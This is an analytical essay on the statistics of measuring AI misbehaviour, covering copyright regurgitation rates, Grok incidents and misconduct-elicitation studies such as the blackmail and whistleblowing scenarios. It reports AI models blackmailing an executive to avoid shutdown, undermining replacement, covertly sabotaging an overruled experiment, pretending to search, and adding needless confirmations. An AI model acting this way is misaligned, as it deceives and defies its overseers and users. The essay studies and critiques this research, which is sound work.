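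A court filing by OpenAI (2025) describes how the Times and other news publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. The two sides settled on 20 million, which the publishers chose from a list of metadata such as creation dates. OpenAI then offered to hand over only the conversations that matched agreed search terms, but the publishers wanted all of them. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce them all. OpenAI had a serious privacy argument, since over 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers. But the publishers had the better statistical case, because a search for a newspaper's name misses any chat in which the model repeats an article without naming its source.

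In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The count of 24 works out to 1.2 per million. If the sample behaves like a random one, the true rate is between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million, allowing only for sampling error. The success rate implied by OpenAI's account of Exhibit J is roughly a thousand to four thousand times higher.

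OpenAI appears to be right that verbatim copying is rare in ordinary use, but most people ask ChatGPT about things unrelated to the news. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their request, which is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. If the 24 reproductions all fall within that group, they make up roughly 2% to 12% of it. In that case, "almost never" is a fair description of ChatGPT as a whole, but not of how it responds when someone asks about these publishers' articles. Even at 1.2 reproductions per million conversations, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200.

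#### Which conversations survive

The publishers also dispute whether the records are complete. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked the judge to sanction OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. They argue that OpenAI meant to hide how often its models reproduce their articles, according to *Le New York Times accuse OpenAI d'avoir menti sur son incapacité technique*.

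Deleting conversations doesn't by itself bias the rate. If the missing conversations resembled the surviving ones, 24 in 20 million would still be a good estimate, no matter how many billions were deleted. The rate would be too low if people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were more likely than others to delete their chats, or if the missing logs came from a period when the model copied more. OpenAI was working to reduce regurgitation throughout, so the dates of the sampled conversations matter.

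Each side also chooses what evidence to show the court. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October 2026 after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. Undisclosed funding gives readers a reason to ask which other studies never appeared, though it doesn't make a study wrong.

#### What the court has to decide

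The case is now one of a group of about a dozen. In September 2026, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on November 6. He had not ruled five days later, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

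The rate of copying may matter less to the outcome than one would expect from the argument about it. The publishers' own motion covers only training, and whether a company may copy articles for training doesn't depend on what the model later repeats. The rate is more relevant to market harm, one of the factors courts weigh, because a couple of dozen copied passages would replace few subscriptions. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers reply that the defendants carry the burden of proof on market harm. They also object to chatbot answers based on articles just retrieved. Such answers can compete with the originals without repeating them, so they wouldn't be included in a count of verbatim passages.

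### Grok and the charge of manipulation

When a model gives an embarrassing reply, its developers often say that users manipulated it. Elon Musk did so twice in 2025 about Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI runs on the social network X. In July, after Grok praised Hitler in public replies, Musk wrote that it had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please. In November, after Grok ranked Musk above leading athletes and thinkers, he blamed "adversarial prompting".

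Some users were trying to provoke Grok during the July incident. A few days later, xAI explained more fully that a change to Grok's instructions, in force for about 16 hours, had led it to echo the tone and views of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI said it had tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. The provocative posts contributed too, but people had been baiting Grok long before the instructions changed.

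That comparison can test any claim of manipulation. If users' wording is the whole explanation, the same posts should produce the same replies under the old instructions. For the November incident, a tester could repeatedly ask Grok plain comparison questions, some naming Musk and others naming only other famous people. Simply asking which of two people is fitter isn't manipulative, so any flattery in the reply would have to come from the model or its instructions.

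### Screenshots and complaints

The public mostly saw Grok's replies as screenshots, which go through two selections. Users word their messages to get a certain reply, then publish the replies worth showing.

The second step, choosing which chats to post, can have a far stronger effect than the first. Suppose one chat in 10,000 contains a shocking reply, and users post one in 20 of those chats but only one in 100,000 of the others. Posting multiplies the odds by 5,000, from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 2, so about a third of the screenshots show a shocking reply. A screenshot also tends to leave out earlier turns and failed attempts. It can still prove that a reply is possible if someone else can reproduce it from the full conversation.

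Complaint records are biased in a different direction, because people complain when they don't get what they want. In the profession example, a nurse who is refused may well write to the developer, while liars who get an answer keep quiet. Between the first month and the second, the number of liars who get an answer rises from 5 to 105, but complaints probably fall, since 100 people who used to be refused no longer are. A developer who judged the rule by complaints would mistakenly conclude that it was working better.

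Both kinds of record are good for finding problems to investigate, but not for estimating how common they are. In the profession example, even a random sample of conversations isn't enough, because the text doesn't reveal who is lying.

### One policy for everyone who might send the message

A model usually can't verify who is writing. In the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and to choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to do harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer can do little harm.

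The arithmetic is simple. Let f be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, B the benefit of answering an honest sender and H the harm of answering a dishonest one. Answering everyone does more good than harm if

H / B < (1 − f) / f

In the first month of the profession example, f is 5%, and answering is worthwhile as long as the harm from one bad answer is less than 19 times the benefit of one good answer. In the second month, f is 52.5%, and the limit drops to 0.9 times. Suppose each good answer gains one unit and each bad answer loses five. The policy then gains 95 − 25 = 70 units in the first month and loses 525 − 95 = 430 in the second. A developer who chose the policy from the first month's data would have made a bad mistake even though the data were accurate.

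The value of f that matters is therefore the one that will hold after users have learned the policy. This is the same problem Jury faces. At the extremes, the developer hardly needs to know f, because users gain nothing by claiming a profession if the model never gives instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, or if it answers everyone's questions about ordinary painkillers. The difficult requests are those in between, where the right answer depends on who is asking and anyone can claim a profession.

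If the model stops answering, 95 honest nurses lose a useful reply because of what 105 other people did. No truthful statement the nurses could type would set them apart, since the liars can type it too. A rule based on wording also favours practised users over people who ask plainly and accept the first refusal. Refusing may bring little benefit if the answer is in any nursing textbook, because H should count only the harm that a refusal would prevent.

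Better evidence about the sender can recover some of the loss. The constitution allows Claude to give more latitude on drug doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people pose as doctors to get past refusals. Suppose a credential check stops 90% of the liars but also turns away 10% of the nurses, who have no login or don't want to give their names. With the second month's figures and the same harm ratio, the policy would go from a loss of 430 units to a gain of about 33, though nine or ten nurses would still get no answer.

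## Misconduct scenarios revised until the model misbehaves

Safety researchers write a fictional situation in which lying, sabotage or blackmail would help an AI model reach some goal, run the model in it, and rewrite the situation if the model doesn't misbehave. Several of the best-known reports of misconduct by AI models come from scenarios revised this way.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

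Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, led by Aengus Lynch, tested models as email assistants at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model can read all the employees' emails, which reveal that a senior executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down later that day. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

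The researchers were open about having built the scenario to produce this result. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic emphasized how the tests limited the models' choices. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the researchers acknowledged in supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. In a post quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch described "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude" and being shocked to find that the same prompts worked on every other leading model.

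A rate of 96% is too high to be due to chance, and more runs of the same prompt would give a similar figure. But it is the elicitation probability of a single input that the researchers found by searching for failures, so it is very little evidence about prevalence. The results on other companies' models add some information because the researchers had tuned the prompts on Claude. If the prompts had only exploited an oddity of Claude's training, they should have failed on the other models.

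### Newer models and added instructions

A May 2026 replication of this scenario covered 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed the executive in at most 1% of runs, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. However, Sonnet 4.6 also recognised the scenario as a test. Three of the four DeepSeek models still blackmailed the executive in more than 90% of runs.

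The replication also tried adding an instruction not to jeopardise human safety:

| Model | Blackmail, standard prompt | Blackmail, safety instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in about ten of every eleven runs. With the added instruction, it did so in about one of every eleven. Wording can also raise the rate. Ministral 8B, a small model, went from 18% to 68% when the prompt said that all strategies were acceptable. A blackmail rate therefore applies to a model combined with a particular system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives it), and every company that deploys a model can write its own system prompt.

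Results on blackmail also do not generalize to other kinds of misconduct. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone on the standard prompt, but it leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs of a companion scenario. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed the executive in 71% of runs, but it canceled an emergency call and left him to die in only 4% of runs of another scenario.

### The "snitching" demonstration

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes a prompt that asked Claude Opus 4 to write audit logs about a company's internal documents. The model often emailed the media and the FBI instead. Many other models did the same if they had an email tool. Only Claude Opus 4 still did it with just a command line connected to the internet, which is closer to how companies deploy such models.

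Even that version had some strange details. In one document, the company suspected its AI logging tool of helping a whistleblower, and another proposed shutting the tool down. The system prompt told the model to decide for itself when and how to use its tools, and added that nobody would monitor its outputs.

A later analysis left the lines about monitoring out of every version of the prompt. It then tried deleting the sentence about deciding how to use the tools and merging the log writer into the command line, so that the model had one ordinary tool instead of two. With this less strange prompt, the whistleblowing disappeared, even though the model had the same reasons to report the company.

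These runs used no step-by-step reasoning and ended after four turns, which may have missed around half of the cases. The documents were also the ones that had produced the most whistleblowing before, so regression to the mean would have lowered the rate somewhat even without edits, though it is unlikely to have eliminated the behaviour.

Such small details may matter because a language model learns from text, and an unusual combination of details can make misconduct the likely continuation. Suppose that only one in 10,000 stories about an office AI involves a leak, but this combination of details is 50,000 times as common in stories with a leak as in those without. In a story with these details, the odds of a leak are then about 5 to 1 in favor, instead of 9,999 to 1 against. Each detail may look innocent to a human reader, because it is mostly the combination that predicts a leak.

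### Two arguments from a staged failure

People use demonstrations like these to support two different conclusions, and the snitching result affects them differently.

According to the argument from similar situations, nobody will ever send a model this exact prompt, but somebody will send one that is alike in the ways that matter. The argument holds only if similar situations make up a reasonable share of real use. If a behaviour disappears when the researcher merges two tools, that share is probably tiny, so the argument is very weak for snitching.

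The argument from training is that developers train models not to act against the people they work for, so a failure in any scenario, however odd, suggests a flaw in that training which may appear elsewhere or in later models. Realism matters less for this argument, but the researcher has to show that the scenario revealed something about the model and didn't simply lead it to play a role.

A further experiment on the snitching prompt tried to distinguish between these possibilities. It replaced parts of one document with heavy hints that the model could exploit a security hole to start mass-producing paperclips, a standard example of a pointless AI goal. Neither Claude Opus 4 nor Claude Sonnet 4 did so, apart from rare runs in which the model said it was investigating the problem. Strong hints alone were therefore not enough to elicit just any behaviour, which suggests that snitching was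 closer to the models' trained character than paperclip production was. This is only weak evidence of a flaw in training, because such a strange prompt may also change how a model behaves.

### The size of the search

The argument from similar situations depends heavily on how the researcher found the scenario. If someone draws 300 situations at random from real use and the model misbehaves in one of them, it probably misbehaves in about one in 300 real situations. The same failure is much less worrying if someone had to generate 10 million situations to find it.

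When researchers revise a scenario step by step, the number of attempts understates how many possible scenarios they have effectively searched. Suppose a scenario has ten details with four possible wordings each, and each detail affects the model separately. A researcher who tests the four wordings of each detail in turn and keeps the most effective one will find the best of 4^10 combinations, or about a million, in only 40 trials. "Hundreds of prompts" could therefore produce a scenario that random sampling would almost never find.

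How often the misbehaviour would occur in real use also depends on how many of the scenario's details it requires. Suppose a scenario has five unusual details, each of which occurs independently in 5% of real deployments. All five occur together in about one deployment in 3.2 million. If the model misbehaves only when all five are present, the problem is extremely rare, although it could still occur about 300 times in a service with a billion conversations. If any two of the details are enough, about one deployment in 44 is at risk. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the full scenario alone, so it helps to remove details and report whether the model still misbehaves.

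In three more realistic rewrites of the blackmail scenario, the company planned to switch one of its products from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half it tried to undermine the switch, for example by telling other employees about the affair or inventing technical problems. The rewrites kept the system prompt's instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Deleting that instruction from one of the rewrites ended the resistance in all ten runs, but deleting it from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail. The effect of removing a detail can evidently depend on the rest of the prompt.

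### Circular analysis

Removing details from a scenario can also mislead researchers if their analysis is circular. Circular analysis means choosing a test setting because it showed an effect, then using the same setting or data to measure or explain that effect. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in research on misconduct. A researcher writes a scenario in which a company threatens to shut a model down, sees no misconduct, and revises the scenario until some appears. The researcher then removes the threat, sees less misconduct, and concludes that the model was trying to preserve itself.

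A researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. Suppose a researcher writes 20 variants of a scenario, and the model has a 2% chance of misbehaving in each run of any variant. With 50 runs each, a variant produces one failure on average, but some produce none and others several. The variant with the most failures will have a little over three on average, or about 6%, even though the true rate is 2%. There is an 80% chance that at least one variant produces three or more.

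The researcher now takes the best variant, removes the shutdown threat, and runs it another 50 times. The expected result is one failure, or 2%, so removing the threat appears to have cut misconduct by two thirds. The researcher would expect the same apparent drop after removing the company's name, removing the weather, or changing nothing. Rerunning the unedited variant alongside the edited one, and comparing only the new runs, would expose the mistake.

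Fresh runs don't solve the problem if the variants have different underlying rates of misconduct. Suppose most wordings of a scenario produce misconduct 2% of the time, but one in 100 produces it 60% of the time for reasons nobody understands. A researcher who searches for misconduct will settle on one of the 60% wordings. Almost any edit will then produce an ordinary wording and lower the rate to 2%, however many runs the researcher does. The fall is real, but it isn't evidence about the threat in particular, since most other edits would have had the same effect.

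In the original blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 often guessed from the surname of the executive's lover that she was related to the chief executive. This accident of wording gave the model another reason to suspect that something was wrong.

The remedy for this is a placebo, an edit of similar size that should make no difference. Thomson's tool, Prism, used one when it tested whether two lines encouraging GPT-4.1 to act independently caused the blackmail. In one version it deleted the lines, and in another it replaced them with dull sentences of the same length about the company's software. An earlier round without the placebo had suggested that the lines weren't the cause. In a second check, GPT-4.1 used the affair as leverage in all 50 runs, 25 with the lines and 25 without.

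However, GPT-4.1 may have changed how it blackmailed. Direct threats fell from 80% to 56% of those runs, and the model turned to indirect methods such as telling an ally to apply the pressure. With so few runs, the fall in direct threats could be due to chance. The original study's scorers count only threats that mention the affair in an email to the executive, so they would have recorded this change of tactics as a fall in blackmail.

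### Twelve factors varied at random

Järviniemi and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, tested models for what they call unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that people would disapprove of. In one test, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The first versions of their tests typically produced no misconduct, so they also had to revise the tests.

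They built 11 test environments in which they could vary 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model that plans ahead to protect its goals:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people at the company want
- whether anyone threatens to replace or restrict the model
- whether a human will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would actually work
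- whether anyone can read its reasoning

The other six were the amount of irrelevant material, the date, the name of the tag around the model's reasoning, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, to act independently, or to reason in a particular way.

To guard against circular analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of the factors, and kept revisions that raised the average rate of misconduct over these combinations. Chance runs of misconduct were then as likely without a shutdown threat as with one, so they didn't systematically make threats look important. This protection is incomplete because a revision that increases misconduct only when there is a threat also raises the average, and keeping it makes the environment more sensitive to threats. The researchers say it is hard to assess how well their measures worked.

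They registered their research questions and analysis before the study, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They then collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here P is the chance of unsanctioned behaviour, b sets the base rate for a model and environment, and each c gives the effect of one factor F. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other factors are. The deleted instruction in the blackmail rewrites shows that this assumption can fail, so the results are averages over many combinations.

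Strategic and non-strategic factors predicted unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. To measure the strategic share, Järviniemi and colleagues averaged how much the strategic factors explain alone and how much they add once the regression already includes the others. This share was slightly over half overall and between 30% and 70% for most models. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable, although some evidence suggested that stronger models react more to goal conflicts.

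The share depends on which factors the researchers chose and how strongly they worded them, so it doesn't show that models are "half strategic". Järviniemi and colleagues say that they don't know whether half is high or low. The results for individual factors are easier to interpret. Where giving a model a goal or a conflict had a large effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time, across many models and environments. This result, from a method designed to avoid circular analysis, supports the 2025 blackmail study's finding that conflicts and threats increase misconduct.

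Whether an unsanctioned action would work had little effect on the models' behavior. It should have a large effect on a model that is carefully pursuing an outcome, so this is some evidence that dramatic details in a prompt influence models more than consequences do. However, the cues about consequences were often subtle, and the models may have missed them.

Large effects can also have harmless causes. The newest Claude models in the study reacted very strongly to goal conflict in an environment where a user asked them to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models often asked the user for clarification before acting. This counted as unsanctioned behavior because the email didn't go out in time.

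The study's random combinations help to show which details matter within an environment, but the researchers had still revised all 11 environments to bring out unsanctioned behaviour. They write that their measures "do not touch on ecological validity", meaning whether the results hold in realistic settings. The study's absolute rates are therefore no better as estimates of prevalence than the 96% for blackmail.

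### What an existence proof needs

Summerfield and colleagues, also at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote the best-known critique of this kind of research. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were excited when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

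They find similar faults in research on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers didn't intend. Researchers often rely on striking examples, and many studies have no control condition. An elaborate story can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert and then says that another is better, nobody is alarmed when the model wavers between them. Some reports of models resisting shutdown involve the same kind of contradictory instructions. Running the dessert version as a control would show how much of the apparent resistance is confusion.

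Critics of the blackmail study object that it shows models *can* behave unethically but reveals little about how likely they are to do so, because nobody knows whether the behaviour would occur in a less contrived scenario.

Defenders of the study largely accept this but reply that it was meant as red teaming, not as a measure of likelihood. It tested the claim that safety training stops a model from doing such things, and a single counterexample can disprove that claim without a representative sample. Anthropic had trained Claude not to blackmail people even in unrealistic situations, so the failure was worth knowing about and fixing.

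Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single incident may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repetition can show which. This is a good objection to some famous anecdotes, but not to the blackmail result, which occurred in 96% of runs and on many models. That result shows that models can resort to blackmail, but Summerfield and colleagues are right that it shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

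In the follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about selecting for misbehavior. They deliberately searched for new failures in simulated deployments and published the clearest transcripts they found. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment on welfare grounds, and the project's leaders overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and only once.

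Lynch and colleagues warn readers not to rank the models by these rates, because they developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might misbehave just as often in a scenario developed against it. Also, a score of zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Tailoring can't be the whole explanation for Gemini's result, though, since the scenario was also tailored to Claude Opus 4.5, which never interfered covertly in its 20 runs.

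### Tests that stop at the first failure

Software can now do much of this searching. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that takes a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios that might produce it, and has an AI model act out each one with the model under test. The acting model plays the user and any software tools, adapting to the replies to bring out the behaviour. The conversation ends when the acting model succeeds or runs out of turns. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

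The share of conversations in which the model misbehaves grows with the number of turns allowed, just as the best result improves with the number of attempts. A model with an independent 3% chance of misbehaving on each turn will misbehave in 26% of conversations of up to ten turns. Ending a conversation when the model first misbehaves doesn't change that 26%, because the conversation would count as a failure whatever the model did later.

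Early stopping hides what the model would have done next. A model that lies on the fourth turn, where the transcript ends, might have corrected itself on the fifth.

The elicitation rate also depends on which model does the acting. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models they had instructed to behave oddly, including one that became peppier during a conversation. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the acting model, the peppy model scored about six points higher than a normal one. With GPT-5, the gap was one point.

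### Models revised until they pass

A developer can also select in the opposite direction, by keeping the test fixed and revising the model until it passes. The released model is therefore guaranteed to pass that test. The covariance in the identity at the start becomes negative, because the test consists of inputs on which this model rarely fails.

Luck alone can produce this effect. Suppose every version of a model misbehaves 2% of the time, and a version passes if it shows no misconduct in 100 runs. Each version has a 13% chance of passing. A developer who tries ten versions has a 76% chance of finding at least one that passes, even though all ten are equally safe. Running the chosen version through the same scenarios again would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal whether training had fixed the model's behaviour only in those scenarios.

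A critic raised this worry about Claude 4 because Anthropic had run the same tests on many versions during training. Members of Anthropic's alignment team replied that they hadn't trained hard against a fixed set of tests and had kept varying how they probed the model. They conceded that a developer who revises a model until its best testers find nothing wrong faces much the same problem.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). Good scores on the original scenarios are partly to be expected, because the new training material included stories in which AI characters face the same kind of predicament and choose not to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on cases like the test improved their scores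 on that test but not on separate audits. But training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas also cut its own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training looked quite different from the test.

Scenarios that came from a different search are a better check. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 took an unsanctioned action in 22% of its 29,550 runs. That figure isn't comparable with the zero rate of blackmail, because many of the actions were much milder and the researchers took more samples where they expected to learn more. Claude Opus 4.6 never blackmailed the executive in the May 2026 replication, but in the scenario about the disputed experiment it interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time.

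## Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic as predictors of deployment: OpenAI's GPT-5 releases

A developer about to release a model wants to know whether it will misbehave more or less often than the model it replaces. Outsiders can seldom check such a prediction, because doing so requires access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, had that access. For three releases in the GPT-5 series, they compared predictions from deliberately difficult prompts and from a random sample of ordinary traffic with how often the model misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations after release. They fixed the predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

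### A difficult set and a random sample

OpenAI's difficult set, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, like the set that produced GPT-5.5's high failure rate on harassment. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced these prompts to measure progress. They could do so even if every failure rate were far higher than in real use, as long as the two rose and fell together.

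The other method, deployment simulation, begins with a uniform random sample of messages that users sent to the previous model. The researchers cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using a separate prompt for each. After the release, it uses the same prompts to label a sample of real conversations with the new model.

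Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that users began with model Y. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore r(5.4 → 5.2). Selecting conversations at random does not bias the estimate for the old model's traffic, but the forecast depends on the new model's traffic being similar.

### Twelve out of thirteen against seven

Challenging Prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 and Challenging Prompts in seven. The table shows the six that Challenging Prompts missed, with real and simulated rates per 100,000 turns:

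| Category and release | Real rate | Simulated rate | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
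| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

Half of these misses are ties. None of the four models failed on an extremism prompt, so the set couldn't predict a direction. Counting a tie as a miss is reasonable because it gives a developer no warning, but making no prediction does less harm than making a wrong one. Excluding the extremism prompts, the score is nine out of ten against seven out of ten.

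The simulation's three successes on extremism are also weaker evidence of its accuracy than they seem. It forecast 1.3 per 100,000 every time, or two or three cases in a sample of about 200,000 conversations. Guessing 1.3 before each release, without running a simulation, would have got all three directions right.

The clearest reversal is in violent wrongdoing, meaning help with violent crime, where the real rate and the failure rate on Challenging Prompts moved in opposite directions at all three releases. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns, while the failure rate on Challenging Prompts more than doubled. With GPT-5.2, the real rate rose by about a quarter and the failure rate on Challenging Prompts halved, though the simulation was also wrong about this release.

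The whole gap between 12 and 7 comes from two categories, so it is weaker evidence than 13 independent trials would be. On the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight, hardly better than chance. Some of the changes on Challenging Prompts were probably noise as well. OpenAI reported statistically significant changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in only two categories, non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. Neither the misleading rise for violent wrongdoing nor the rise for hate, which counts as one of the seven successes, was significant.

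### How a test can get worse while the model gets better

Suppose that 100,000 turns include 1,000 ordinary questions about violence and 50 hard ones. The old model fails on 3% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the hard ones, or 35 times in all, 30 of them on ordinary questions. The new model fails on 1% of the ordinary questions and 20% of the hard ones, or 20 times in all. Users see fewer failures, but a test made only of the hard questions shows the failure rate doubling.

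These figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published which prompts caused the real reversal. But the same kind of reversal can happen whenever a new model improves on common requests and gets worse on the unusual ones in the test. In the identity for comparing two models, the covariance between the selection weights and the difference in failure rates then outweighs the real improvement.

The opposite error arises when a new model has a weakness that its predecessors lacked, because their recorded failures include no examples of it. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment and found calculator hacking by automatically searching the replies for new kinds of misconduct. This result is encouraging, but detecting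 one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many subtler ones such a search would miss.

The difficult prompts also seem to measure something general, such as how readily a model refuses in doubtful cases. On these prompts, every category except extremism got worse with GPT-5.1 and improved with GPT-5.2. In real use, five of the nine categories got worse with GPT-5.1 and four improved. The simulation has a similar problem, because it predicted that all nine categories would improve with GPT-5.2, and three got worse.

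### A line through three points

To turn Challenging Prompts into a forecast of the actual rate, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is its failure rate in deployment. They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used those values to predict GPT-5.4's deployment rate from its rate on the difficult prompts. This would correct for the effect of selecting difficult prompts if selection always inflated the failure rate in the same way.

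Three points are too few to tell whether failures on difficult prompts predict trouble in use. Fitting a line's slope and intercept leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter around it, so the 95% margin on the slope is 12.7 standard errors either way, compared with about two when data are plentiful. For violent wrongdoing, the published rates give a slope of about −0.6, which would mean that a model failing more of the difficult prompts causes less trouble in use. But the margin is nearly four either way, so the data are also compatible with a steep positive slope.

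Counts of zero are a further problem because zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a failure to each count. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so its count became one half, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had given 12.0. For extremism, where earlier models had no failures either, the line gave 0.1 and the real rate was 4.6.

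Overall, the simulation came closer than the fitted line in six of the nine categories. The formal comparison scored each forecast p by its negative log-likelihood per turn:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of bad replies among N. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference in score would be as likely to favour one as the other. There are 2⁹, or 512, ways to assign the nine signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result does, which gives p = 0.047.

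Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this figure can't count as confirmation. Their first forecasts, registered on 6 March 2026, around the release of GPT-5.4, give p = 0.13. In April, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which give p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found and fixed an error that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates too weak. The correction was right, but it meant the test was no longer blind.

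### Predicting no change

A developer can also forecast without testing anything, by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation did not beat this assumption (p = 0.66). A selection of the GPT-5.4 results shows why, again per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
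| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and a forecast that assumed no change would have missed the tripling. But the simulation predicted that fabricated facts would halve when they became more common, and it underpredicted calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Eight of its 11 forecasts for disallowed content (the nine categories plus mental health and emotional reliance) were also too low, and underestimating is the worse error in a safety forecast.

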